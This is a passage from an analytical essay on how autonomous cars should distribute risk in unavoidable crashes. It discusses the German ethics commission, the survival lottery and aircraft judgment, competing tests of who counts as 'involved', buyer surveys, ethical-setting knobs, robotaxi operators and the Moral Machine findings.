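Some rules that do meet the condition still seem wrong. Hübner and White discuss the philosopher John Harris's survival lottery, a thought experiment in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed whenever that person's organs could save two or more patients. The lottery lowers everyone's chance of an early death and nobody knows beforehand who will lose, yet most people find it unacceptable. Hübner and White use the example against Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who had defended harm minimisation by arguing that nobody knows which position they will occupy in a crash. The objection applies equally well to the commission's version of that argument.

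The commission refused to draw this conclusion. It did not accept that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. Even so, a maker who had done everything reasonable to prevent such a death would not be liable for it, and the same applies to deaths caused by faulty airbags.

### The aircraft judgment

The ban on offsetting lives follows the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. In January 2003, an armed man circled above Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. In response to that and the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, which allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Several frequent flyers challenged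 the law, and the court struck it down.

The court found that the constitution did not permit such a use of military weapons at home. Its more famous reason was that shooting down a hijacked plane violates the dignity of the passengers, who are already helpless, by treating them as mere objects in an operation to rescue others. The court rejected the argument that they would die anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live and because people on the ground can rarely be sure that the passengers will die. It called the idea that passengers consent by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". If only the hijackers were aboard, shooting down the plane would not violate their dignity, since they started the attack and could call it off.

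Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, gave its members' reason for treating crash software differently from the plane in a TUM interview, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He said the plane contains real people whom we can identify, whereas general programming does not determine who the victims will be.

That distinction is weaker than it sounds. The court struck down a statute, not an order to fire at a particular plane. When parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be aboard a hijacked plane, just as a programmer does not know who will be on a crossing. The statute might even have passed the commission's own test. If hijacked passengers are going to die in any case, shooting the plane down adds very little to air travellers' risk and saves people on the ground, so the statute lowers almost everyone's risk before anyone knows who will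 be involved.

Von Ungern-Sternberg draws a better distinction between the aircraft law, which authorised the state to kill, and a rule for crash software, which distributes the risks of a kind of traffic that society already accepts, to protect as many lives as possible. She therefore thinks German law permits software that takes the number of potential victims into account. Her argument is convincing when the car is comparing probabilities, but less so when it would have to steer into someone who had been safe and would almost certainly die.

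It seemed reasonable to the commission to demand that a car take the action that would kill the fewest people when several are already in immediate danger. But its members had not reached a consensus "in every respect" on such cases and recommended further study.

German criminal lawyers have a similar dispute about a case that Hans Welzel described in 1951. A runaway goods wagon is heading for a crowded passenger train, and a railwayman diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. According to von Ungern-Sternberg, the prevailing view is probably that the law can excuse such a killing only if the victims and the people saved were already in the same danger. The workers were in no danger until the wagon was diverted. For a car, the test depends on where the victim was standing. If three people are in the car's lane and it can steer to hit only one of them, that person was already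 in danger. Like the workers on the siding, a fourth person on the pavement was not.

### The cliff road

In section 1.7, on occupants, the commission held that nobody may oblige a driver or user to give up their life for others, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. It then repeated that people involved in mobility risks must not sacrifice people who are not. A case elsewhere in the report makes these two positions hard to reconcile.

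The commission considered a case in which a highly automated car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. The car can go over the cliff and kill its driver, or head towards the children. The commission used the case to make a point about freedom and did not say what the car should do. In an ordinary car, the driver would decide whether to risk her own death. Here a programmer would have decided for her, so even a correct decision would not be her own.

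Lütge did answer a version of the case in his interview. A child appears on a narrow road with a rock face on one side and a drop on the other, and the car cannot stop in time. He said programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the only option is to brake as effectively as possible.

The child is presumably the non-involved party in this scene, if anyone is, and Lütge's answer allows the child to die so that the driver can live. If "sacrificing" people includes letting them die when the car could have saved them, the two principles contradict each other, because one forbids driving off the cliff and the other forbids hitting the child. They are consistent only if "sacrificing" means redirecting the danger onto someone who was safe. On that reading, the car may not drive over the edge or mount a pavement, so it stays in its lane and brakes.

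The narrow reading of "sacrifice" differs from occupant priority because it protects whoever was out of danger to begin with. That is the driver in the cliff road case, but it can also be a passer-by. Von Ungern-Sternberg imagines a lorry that has strayed into the car's lane. A head-on collision would kill the car's occupant, but swerving onto the roadside would kill a passer-by. A car that put its occupant first would swerve, but under the narrow reading it is not allowed to, so the occupant dies.

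One problem with this reading is that it depends on what counts as the car's default course. On a bend above a cliff, a car that held its wheel still would drive over the edge, so the default has to be following the lane. The reading also leaves open how much risk counts as a sacrifice. In the barrier example from the first section, swerving gives the occupant only a 2% risk of death. Section 1.7 probably permits this swerve because it is about people giving up their lives, but one manufacturer could set the limit at 1% and another at 50%, and both could claim to follow the commission.

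Von Ungern-Sternberg rejects any preference for occupants when the choice is between one life and another. Criminal law may excuse a driver who kills to save herself, because the law does not demand that anyone give up their own life. But a person riding in a driverless car makes no such decision. Von Ungern-Sternberg compares her to a passenger on a train or plane, who cannot influence the course of an accident.

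### Who counts as involved

The commission did not define "involved" or "non-involved", and Hübner and White show that the words can mean at least two things. Under the first meaning, which might be called the path test, a person is uninvolved if she would be harmed only if the car changed course. Under the second, the expectation test, she is uninvolved if she can fairly expect to be safe where she is and does not take part in the traffic or benefit from it. Kauppinen's test of responsibility, from the previous section, gives a third meaning, which depends on whether a person acted voluntarily, could have known of the risk and had a reasonable alternative.

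The table applies the three tests to some ordinary road users.

| Person | Path test | Expectation test | Responsibility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi rider | Uninvolved if staying in lane leaves her unhurt | Involved | Slightly responsible, unless she had no reasonable alternative |
| Bus passenger | Uninvolved unless the car is heading for the bus | Involved | Slightly responsible at most |
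| Careful driver of another car | Uninvolved unless the car is heading for hers | Involved | Slightly responsible |
| Pedestrian crossing against the light | Involved if in the car's path | Involved | Responsible, unless she has an excuse |
| Person on the pavement | Uninvolved unless the car is already heading there | Uninvolved | Not responsible |

The choice of test can decide who dies. Under the path test, the driver on the cliff road is uninvolved, which supports Lütge's answer. Under the expectation test, everyone already on the road is arguably involved, and Hübner and White would minimise harm among the involved. With several children ahead and one person in the car, that would mean sending the car over the cliff, which Lütge says no programmer may choose. It is also odd to say that a small child has accepted the dangers of the road.

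A robotaxi rider is a little more responsible for the danger than a bus passenger. A bus runs to its timetable whoever boards it, so one more passenger hardly adds to the danger, whereas a robotaxi usually makes a trip because somebody ordered it. But this difference seems far too small to settle who should die. The aircraft judgment also counts against treating either of them as a risk creator. Airline passengers choose a form of transport that can endanger people on the ground, and the court still called them "uninvolved, innocent people", though it was contrasting them with hijackers, whose crime had created the danger.

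A rider in an autonomous car and a careful driver in another car both chose to travel by car, and neither did anything wrong. Responsibility therefore gives no reason to favour either, so on Kauppinen's view the autonomous car should minimise serious harm.

A pedestrian who crosses against the light seems the easiest case for the view that whoever creates a risk should bear it. Von Ungern-Sternberg accepts such breaches as a legitimate criterion, because people are responsible for their own conduct and the rule would encourage them to obey the signals. But she doubts that a car could reliably recognise a breach and attribute it to the right person. She also mentions that this kind of rule might count cycling without a helmet against a person. That would extend the idea considerably, since a cyclist without a helmet endangers nobody else.

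Two of Kauppinen's cases show how hard it is to recognise responsibility. In one, three friends racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto a footpath, where a man called Sven is walking. In the other, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign, believe the road is closed to traffic, and jump a barrier in front of a car. The driver can hit them or steer at Ned, who is on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks the driver must not steer at Sven, because the friends knowingly took a gamble and should bear the consequences. But the runners could not have known about the danger, so Kauppinen considers them as innocent as Ned and thinks the driver should steer at him to save the three of them.

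From the outside, the two scenes look almost the same. Kauppinen doubts that any car in the near future could infer what people are thinking well enough to tell the scenes apart, and he sees this as a reason to restrict automated driving where cars mix closely with people. He thinks human drivers judge such things fairly well, which may be true when they have time to think but is hard to believe when they have a second left before impact.

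Philosophers also disagree about Ned's case. Hübner and White say that a car must not run into a pedestrian on the pavement even if that would mean fewer deaths, and the commission's ban on sacrificing non-involved parties supports the same conclusion. Kauppinen's view is more consistent about innocence, since Ned and the runners are equally blameless. But it means that anyone on a pavement could be sacrificed, and Hübner and White think people have good reason to want some places where that cannot happen.

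Even clear fault rarely outweighs a large difference in risk. Suppose the pedestrian in the barrier example crossed against the light, and the car otherwise weighs everyone equally. Hitting her is still the worse option unless the car gives her life less than one fifteenth of the weight of the occupant's because she was at fault, which would be a very harsh penalty for an offence usually punished with a small fine.

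The party that most obviously creates the risk is often not at the scene. A robotaxi company decides how many cars to run and where, and an empty car is as dangerous to a pedestrian as a full one. A company can't be physically injured, so its share of the burden has to be financial. German law already makes a vehicle's keeper pay for harm without proof of fault, as the section on liability explains.

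The most defensible part of the commission's rule is therefore the part that requires no judgement about fault. Von Ungern-Sternberg suggests that in a dilemma a car could be confined to its lane, or at least to the road, much as rails confine a train. Hübner and White add that other people could predict such a car more easily. The car should be kept out of only those places where there are people, though, because otherwise it could not swerve onto an empty verge to avoid a child.

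### The European experts' answer

An expert group appointed by the European Commission took a different approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, published in September 2020. The group doubted that a car could switch cleanly from ordinary risk management to special rules for dilemmas, because there is no sharp boundary between the two. So it did not prescribe a solution for every dilemma, and it wanted the public to help work out the principles. The group thought a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash should follow from how the car distributes risk all the time.

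The group also gave more attention to how easily people are hurt than to who created the danger. It recommended that cars adapt their behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists so that these groups are protected as well as other road users. A car can do this without knowing people's intentions, since its sensors can tell a cyclist from a lorry. But under this approach, Kauppinen's reckless friends get the same extra protection as his lost runners.

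Equal protection is also stricter than equal weight. Pedestrians are easier to injure than passengers, so reducing their risk to the passengers' level would take more care around them than harm minimisation requires. This amounts to giving occupants a weight below 1.

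## Who should choose the setting: buyers, makers or the state

The German commission and the European expert group both assumed that one set of rules should govern every car. The alternatives are to let the buyer or the manufacturer decide how much a car favours its occupants. Much of this debate goes back to six online surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published in Science in 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*.

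### The six surveys

The respondents were Americans surveyed between June and November 2015 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and paid 25 cents each. Bonnefon and his co-authors dropped the roughly 10% who failed a simple question about the scenario, and they accept that the rest may not represent the country. In the table, a "harm-minimising" car sacrifices its occupants to save a larger number of pedestrians, and a "self-protective" car never does. Ratings are out of 100.

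| Study | Respondents | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Weigh one passenger's life against ten pedestrians' | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger; 67% expected cars to work that way |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Imagine riding with someone else, then rate the likelihood of buying each car | Median likelihood of 50 for the self-protective car and 19 for the harm-minimising one |
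| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points among several algorithms | Killing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Say whether the law should require the sacrifice | Support was highest for algorithms that save ten people, with a 95% interval for the average of 33 to 46 |
| 6 | 393 | Rate the likelihood of buying with and without such a law | Median of 21 with the law and 59 without |

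When either one passenger or ten pedestrians must die, a car swerves to save the pedestrians if its occupant weight is below 10, and about three quarters of respondents thought this was the moral choice. With one life on each side, the car swerves only if the weight is below 1, and few respondents wanted the passenger to die. A typical respondent would therefore accept a weight between 1 and 10, and probably below 5, because the preference for swerving was already strong when it saved five people. Occupant priority implies a weight well above that range.

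The evidence about buying is weaker. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which put Study 3 to language models, reprints a version of the scenario. The respondent and a family member are crossing a bridge at the speed limit when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can kill all the pedestrians or plunge into the river and kill the two people inside. Respondents answer two moral questions, then say how likely they would be to buy a car that makes each choice. They have just imagined drowning with a relative, which puts them in a different frame of mind from shoppers comparing prices and safety records in a showroom.

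None of the surveys measured the share of people who would buy a harm-minimising car, although many accounts imply that they did. A median of 19 means that half the respondents put their likelihood of buying one at 19 or lower. Respondents were also lukewarm about the self-protective car. Study 6 did not tell people how a car would behave without the law, so the gap between 21 and 59 could reflect dislike of the programming, dislike of government, or both.

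A commentary on *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* objected that the study's scenarios gave only partial information and its questions did not fully capture willingness to buy. The related paper *Autonomous Vehicles* argues that researchers can measure support for harm minimisation once people see themselves as equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian.

### What later surveys found

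In the largest replication, a Japanese study called *Causes of Social Dilemma* (2019), Morita and Managi analysed 14,829 answers to the bridge scenario with ten pedestrians. As in America, people leaned towards swerving as the more moral choice, with an average rating of 59. But their average likelihood of buying was nearly the same for both cars, at 39 for the harm-minimising car and 42 for the self-protective one. About 37% of respondents preferred the self-protective car and 32% the harm-minimising one. The rest rated the two equally, most of them at zero.

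Morita and Managi conclude that Japan has the same social dilemma as America. Of their respondents who thought swerving more moral, 2,489 fit that description because they preferred the car that stays on course, but 3,952 preferred the car that swerves. So 61% of those who favoured swerving and had a preference between the cars wanted to buy the one they approved of.

They also found that the more people believed automated cars would reduce accidents, the more moral they thought swerving was, but the more they leaned towards the self-protective car. That counts against Berkey's hope that explaining the cars' overall safety would make favouritism unnecessary. However, the effect is small, and a correlation doesn't show what would happen if a company convinced people that the cars were safer.

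In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues offered buyers a choice of programs. They surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan.

| Program the respondent would buy | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 46% | 25% |
| Always save occupants | 23% | 16% |
| Always save pedestrians | 23% | 57% |
| Always save occupants, if a young relative often rides in the car | 57% | 40% |
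| Always save pedestrians, if a young relative often walks | 50% | 74% |

Only a minority wanted occupant priority, except in Britain when respondents were asked about a car carrying a young relative. British respondents would also have needed a discount of about £3,170 to choose an occupant-first car over one that saves the most lives, and Japanese respondents about £6,470. But Takaguchi and colleagues report that in a Chinese survey of 580 people by Liu and Liu, respondents would pay more for a car that saves its occupants.

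The most recent study suggests that buyers may not care much whether a car favours its driver or pedestrians. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, ran a choice experiment in which 1,032 Koreans chose between cars that differed in price, yearly accident probability, who was responsible for accidents, whether the algorithm was personalised, and whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on people's choices. They strongly preferred cars with a lower accident probability and cars whose manufacturer or software developer was responsible for accidents. Men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer driver protection, so opposite preferences may cancel out in the average.

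This design is more like real shopping than the bridge scenario is, because the moral question is one feature among several, but it is still hypothetical. In *Willingness to Buy and/or Pay Disparity*, Yoo, Kumagai and colleagues surveyed more than 180,000 people in Japan and found that willingness to buy a fully autonomous car can differ from willingness to pay for one.

### The social dilemma as a game

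Gogoll and Müller argue that letting buyers choose their own settings creates a prisoner's dilemma. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) give the standard definition in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*. Each player either cooperates or defects. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

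In an invented version for cars, everyone owns a car and everyone walks equally often. Each year, every car has a one-in-a-million chance of a dilemma in which it must kill either its one occupant or three pedestrians. Since each dilemma involves three pedestrians, a person's yearly chance of being one of them is three in a million. The table shows one buyer's yearly risk of dying in a dilemma, in chances per million.

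| | Everyone else's car minimises harm | Everyone else's car is self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's car minimises harm | 1 (R) | 4 (S) |
| Buyer's car is self-protective | 0 (T) | 3 (P) |

A self-protective car lowers its buyer's risk by one in a million, whatever other people buy. But if everybody buys one, everybody's risk is three in a million, compared with one in a million if nobody does.

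This argument works only if the people who buy cars are also the people cars endanger. Someone who walks less than a third as much as average is safer when all cars are self-protective than when all cars minimise harm. A person who walks but never rides isn't a player in the game, because she bears the risk but has no car to program. The argument also requires that dilemmas usually set a few occupants against a larger number of people outside. With one life on each side, self-protective cars kill as many people as self-sacrificing ones, so cooperation gains nothing.

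For the choice to be a prisoner's dilemma, buyers also have to care mainly about their own risk. Many of the Japanese respondents apparently did not, and neither did many people in an experiment by de Melo and colleagues. They asked 200 Americans to program a car to hit either five pedestrians or a wall, with a 90% risk of serious injury or death to themselves if they chose the wall. Some participants learned that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, and others that few had. The first group chose the wall more often, but many in the second group chose it too. The danger was hypothetical, but if real buyers behave this way, many will cooperate as long as they expect others to, which is an easier problem than a prisoner's dilemma.

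People may also be more generous with small risks than with certain death. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany where an automated car should drive between two other vehicles. Respondents who imagined themselves inside the car still accepted a slightly higher risk of collision to give more room to the vehicle with more people. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this makes the social dilemma less severe. But where the car should drive is a moral question, and the Americans surveyed in 2015 also answered moral questions unselfishly, then became selfish when asked what they would buy.

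If dilemmas were rarer, the order of the four numbers would stay the same, so buyers would still face a prisoner's dilemma, but they would gain less by choosing a self-protective car. Suppose a buyer would pay £2 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. In the example, a self-protective car is worth an extra £2 a year to her. If dilemmas were a hundred times rarer, it would be worth an extra 2p, and a slight distaste for owning a car that would hit other people to protect her would outweigh that.

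The prices people give in surveys bear no relation to such sums. Takaguchi and colleagues estimate that British buyers would need a discount of £10,700 to accept a car that always saves pedestrians over one that saves the most lives. At £2 per one-in-a-million risk of death, that discount would compensate for about a 1 in 190 chance of dying, so the respondents were probably expressing an attitude rather than pricing a risk.

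The game also doesn't explain why anyone would refuse a harm-minimising car and keep driving themselves, the outcome Bonnefon and his co-authors fear most. Even a purely selfish buyer would switch if the automated car were much safer overall.

### A knob for each passenger

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose letting the passenger choose the setting. Their simplest knob has three positions: altruist, impartial and egoist. A continuous version gives the passenger's life a weight of x and a third party's life a weight of 1 − x, so the occupant weight, the ratio of the two, is x / (1 − x). At x = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the third party's.

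Suppose a car gives harm to its passenger a weight of 0.6 and harm to a pedestrian a weight of 0.4. Swerving carries a 50% risk of killing the passenger, and staying on course carries a 90% risk of killing the pedestrian. The weighted harms are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is only 70%, the weighted harm of staying on course falls to 0.28, and the car stays on course. An impartial car, which weights both harms equally, would swerve in both cases.

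Their main argument is that a knob gives the choice to someone whose own life is at stake, which matters legally. A driver who harms someone to escape a grave and present danger may have a defence of necessity, but a programmer, who is in no danger, often will not.

The defence of necessity requires a present danger, and someone who sets the knob to egoist in her driveway is not yet in danger. Contissa and colleagues think the defence may still cover her because she foresaw the danger. But they also think that choosing in advance removes any difference between staying on course and actively swerving into someone. If she loses that distinction because she chose early, it is not obvious why she should keep the defence.

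Gogoll and Müller object that selfish settings would spread. Contissa and colleagues worry about extreme settings. If a passenger values her life 99 times as much as a stranger's, the car will choose certain death for a pedestrian over a 2% risk of death for her. They suggest a legal limit on how selfish a setting can be, and higher insurance premiums for people who choose egoistic settings.

Insurance premiums could in principle remove the prisoner's dilemma. In the invented example, a self-protective car causes three expected deaths outside it for every million years of use. If insurers had to pay £2 million for each death, the owner's premium would rise by £6 a year, for protection worth £2 a year to her. Even a selfish owner would then choose the impartial setting. This works only if courts award damages close to what people would pay to avoid the risk, and if owners notice a difference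 of £4 a year.

Defenders can also appeal to freedom, since the passenger's own life is at stake. But the pedestrian's life is at stake too, as Thoma's criticism of this argument in the tunnel case implies. Contissa and colleagues see an advantage in letting a parent change the setting when a child is aboard, and the British and Japanese answers suggest that many parents would do so. A pedestrian's chance of survival would then depend on who was in the car, even though she may have a child with her as well.

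### One setting for every car

Gogoll and Müller would take the choice away from buyers. They argue that a mandatory setting that minimises harm is in everyone's considered interest, even though it will sometimes sacrifice a car's own occupants. In the invented game, such a law lowers everyone's risk from three in a million to one in a million.

The American respondents were more willing to let the law require sacrifices from an algorithm than from a human driver, but their average support stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when the sacrifice saved ten people. Bonnefon and his co-authors compare such a law to compulsory immunisation for schoolchildren, which governments impose even though some parents oppose it. They also warn that their results reflect opinion when the issue was still very new. Unpopularity alone is therefore a weak objection to the law, unless it stops people from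 using the cars.

Deciding which setting to impose is harder. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked which program all cars should have, 55% of British respondents chose saving the most lives and 55% of Japanese respondents chose saving pedestrians. Separate national laws could respect both majorities, but Gogoll and Müller's argument would support only the British law, because a car that kills four occupants to save one pedestrian does not serve everyone's considered interest. Even harm minimisation serves that interest only in some traffic conditions. In the earlier example of 100 dilemmas a year, most of them with three occupants and one pedestrian, it made people who only walk worse off.

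Takaguchi and colleagues prefer a personal setting because every mandate they tested reduced willingness to buy. In Britain, 74% of respondents were likely to buy a driverless car when the question left its programming open, but 47% were if all cars had to save their occupants. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60% if all cars had to save pedestrians. But they never asked how likely people would be to buy a car with a choice of settings, so part of the drop may come simply from telling respondents who would die. They also suggest starting with a personal setting and requiring a single setting for all cars once most human-driven cars have gone, which would at least limit the harm if they are wrong about buyers.

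*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and argues for having none. But a car without an ethics setting still has to do something when a crash is unavoidable. If regulators banned ethics settings, whatever the emergency braking software did would become the mandatory setting, and an observer could work out how much weight it implicitly gave occupants relative to other road users.

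### A maker's choice, made public

Where the law sets no rule, the manufacturer chooses. Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) refers to the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, which a later section covers. *Ethics of Self-driving Cars* (Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi, 2022) would divide the decisions among national regulation, manufacturers' policies and buyers' moral attitudes.

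One option is to let each maker choose a setting, provided it tells buyers what the setting is. The maker could publish the weight its cars give to occupants' safety relative to other people's, or describe what the cars do in a standard list of emergencies. Buyers who care could then choose between brands, and no owner would have to program a life-and-death choice into their own car. Cars of the same model would also behave alike, which would make them easier to test.

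If makers chose the setting, they might compete to favour occupants, since passengers decide which car to buy or rent, as Contissa and colleagues point out. Few British or Japanese survey respondents chose occupant priority when the question was neutral, but advertisers could make it more appealing by showing a child in the back seat. However, Daimler's retreat in 2016 suggests that bad publicity can deter makers from favouring occupants, and Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would accept a maker's decision to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger.

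Disclosure is also less useful to pedestrians than to buyers, who can use it to compare brands. Pedestrians cannot choose which cars they encounter, so publishing the setting helps them only if someone with power over the maker reads it and can check that it is true.

So the state has to limit the setting, whoever chooses it. Contissa and colleagues already want a limit on their knob, and de Melo and colleagues suggest giving owners some control within a range that governments and makers allow. The remaining dispute is over how wide that range should be. If it ran from a weight of 1 to 3, a knob would rarely change what a car does. In the barrier example from the first section, cars with those two weights behave differently only if the impact speed falls within a band of about 10 km/h. That seems a small gain in freedom for the trouble of asking every buyer.

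### When riders own nothing

The surveys about buying cars do not settle what people will accept from a robotaxi. A rider who dislikes a company's policy can take a bus, which is far easier than selling a car, so a scandal could quickly drive riders away. But a rider has even less at stake on each trip than a buyer has when choosing a car. If a self-protective car is worth £2 a year to her and she takes 500 rides a year, the benefit is less than half a penny per ride.

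Robotaxis also change who chooses the setting. One operator sets the policy for thousands of cars, so no individual buyer can choose to favour themselves. If the operator has to pay similar damages for deaths inside and outside its cars, it has a financial reason to weigh them about equally. Rival operators might still compete by promising to put riders first, but there are few of them and they can watch each other, so restraint should be easier to sustain than among millions of private owners.

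A robotaxi operator could put the ethical knob in its app, but the case for doing so is weaker than in a private car. Two strangers sharing a taxi might want different settings, a child riding alone should not have to choose one, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a rider. Someone who hires a car for ten minutes also lacks an owner's claim to decide how it behaves, just as passengers in ordinary taxis have never been entitled to choose whom the driver hits in a crash.

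Contissa and colleagues' legal argument for personal choice no longer applies without a knob, because the operator makes the decision and is not itself in danger. While most driverless cars are taxis, the setting is therefore up to either the operator or the state. The state can also regulate taxis more easily than private cars, since it can attach conditions to a handful of operating permits instead of policing the settings of millions of owners.

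## What the Moral Machine and later surveys show

An operator or regulator choosing one setting for thousands of cars may want to know which setting the public would accept. The surveys in the previous section were mostly about what people would buy, but other researchers have asked what a car should do. The largest such project is the Moral Machine, a website that a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016.

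### Forty million decisions

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors to the experiment's website saw pairs of pictures of a driverless car in an unavoidable accident, such as one caused by sudden brake failure, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and a different group if it swerved. In one example, the car either hits three old people who are crossing against the signal or swerves and kills the man, woman and boy inside it.

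Each session had 13 cases. One was entirely random, and the other twelve included two for each of six attributes: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and the number of characters. In every case, the software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car or both were on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

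Awad and colleagues then calculated an average effect for each attribute. This is the probability that visitors spared characters with the attribute, minus the probability that they spared characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else that varied. The effect was 0.49 for youth. In a case with passengers on one side and pedestrians on the other, exactly one group survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the effect in favour of pedestrians is E, then visitors spared them in (1 + E)/2 of such cases.

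The original article shows most of the effects only in a chart. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) gives rounded figures for most of them, but its figures for three attributes vary between passages.

| Preference | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Young over old | 0.5 |
| Lawful pedestrians over unlawful | 0.3 to 0.4 |
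| Higher status over lower | 0.3 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 |
| Women over men | 0.1 (0.3 in one passage) |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 |
| Staying on course over swerving | under 0.1 |

Visitors to the Moral Machine spared the pedestrians about 55% of the time and the passengers about 45%. They cared far more about how many people would die than about whether those people were passengers or pedestrians.

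An average near zero can hide strong disagreement. The same 55% would result if nearly everyone were indifferent, or if 55% of visitors always saved pedestrians and 45% always saved passengers. It also combines pedestrians who cross legally with those who don't. Suppose visitors spared lawful pedestrians in 65% of cases against passengers and jaywalkers in 45%. With equal numbers of each, the overall figure would still be 55%, yet the jaywalkers would usually lose to the passengers. (These figures are invented.)

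Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The weak preference for sparing pedestrians was about the same in all three, and so was the moderate preference for sparing people crossing legally. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is largely Latin American. Individual countries did differ in how much weight they gave to legal crossing, and participants from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

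Two countries with similar averages might not accept the same rule. Takaguchi and colleagues found that Japanese respondents were far keener than British ones on a car that always saves pedestrians.

The visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample. Awad and colleagues reply that they probably resemble the internet-connected people who will use driverless cars first. That defence suits a survey of buyers better than one about pedestrians, who will encounter the cars whether or not they like technology. Awad and colleagues also found that the closer a country is to the United States culturally, the more its visitors answered like Americans, which they take as a sign that the data are reliable. This pattern does show that the answers weren't random, but if technology enthusiasts everywhere lean the same way, the averages would be skewed without changing the differences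 between countries.

The cases are also unrealistic, as Awad and colleagues accept. Visitors knew every character's age and every outcome for certain, whereas a real car would have to estimate both.

### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the website had to choose one group or the other, so they could not say that an attribute should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of allowing that answer. They asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States how to program driverless cars, with a separate question for each attribute. About half had to choose one group, and the rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

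When respondents had to choose between men and women, 87.7% said the car should save women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer, and most respondents also chose it over favouring passengers or pedestrians.

In a further study of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considered age, sex and status.

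In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options mention killing, while the third says only that the car should treat people's lives equally. The third option, they pointed out, could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups. Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second study of 843 Americans, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions. In that study, 92.6% still chose equality for sex, but 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

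The team also published data it had held back. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each attribute, with equality at the midpoint. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference based on those decisions. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position on passengers and pedestrians was equality, as it was among those who moved that particular slider. The two teams' results agree on passengers and pedestrians, but the teams still disagree about age, where the sliders confirmed a strong preference for the young.

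If a car must hit somebody, though, "equally" could mean counting each life the same, which is an occupant weight of 1, or tossing a coin. With one passenger and three pedestrians at risk, a car that counts lives always saves the pedestrians, while one that tosses a coin saves them half the time. Neither method of asking shows which meaning people had in mind, but both meanings count against occupant priority.

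### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

The Moral Machine asked visitors what the car should do but gave them no role in the scene. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked each of their German participants to answer as the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The pictures showed a single-lane road with an obstacle and one or more pedestrians. The car could hit the obstacle, killing everyone inside the car, or hit the pedestrians. In the first two experiments, 325 people (many of them students) and 365 members of an online panel weighed one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians. The next two, with 312 and 388 people, involved one pedestrian and up to ten passengers.

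In all four experiments, people who answered as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people who answered as passengers were the least. But most of those answering as passengers would give up their own lives to save two or more pedestrians.

These majorities can be turned into rough occupant weights. Most observers would sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian, which requires a weight below 1. Most would also sacrifice one pedestrian to save two passengers, which requires a weight above 0.5. If everyone answers according to a fixed weight, the median observer's weight is between 0.5 and 1. The table applies the same reasoning to all three viewpoints, using the online panel for passengers and a fifth experiment, described below, for pedestrians.

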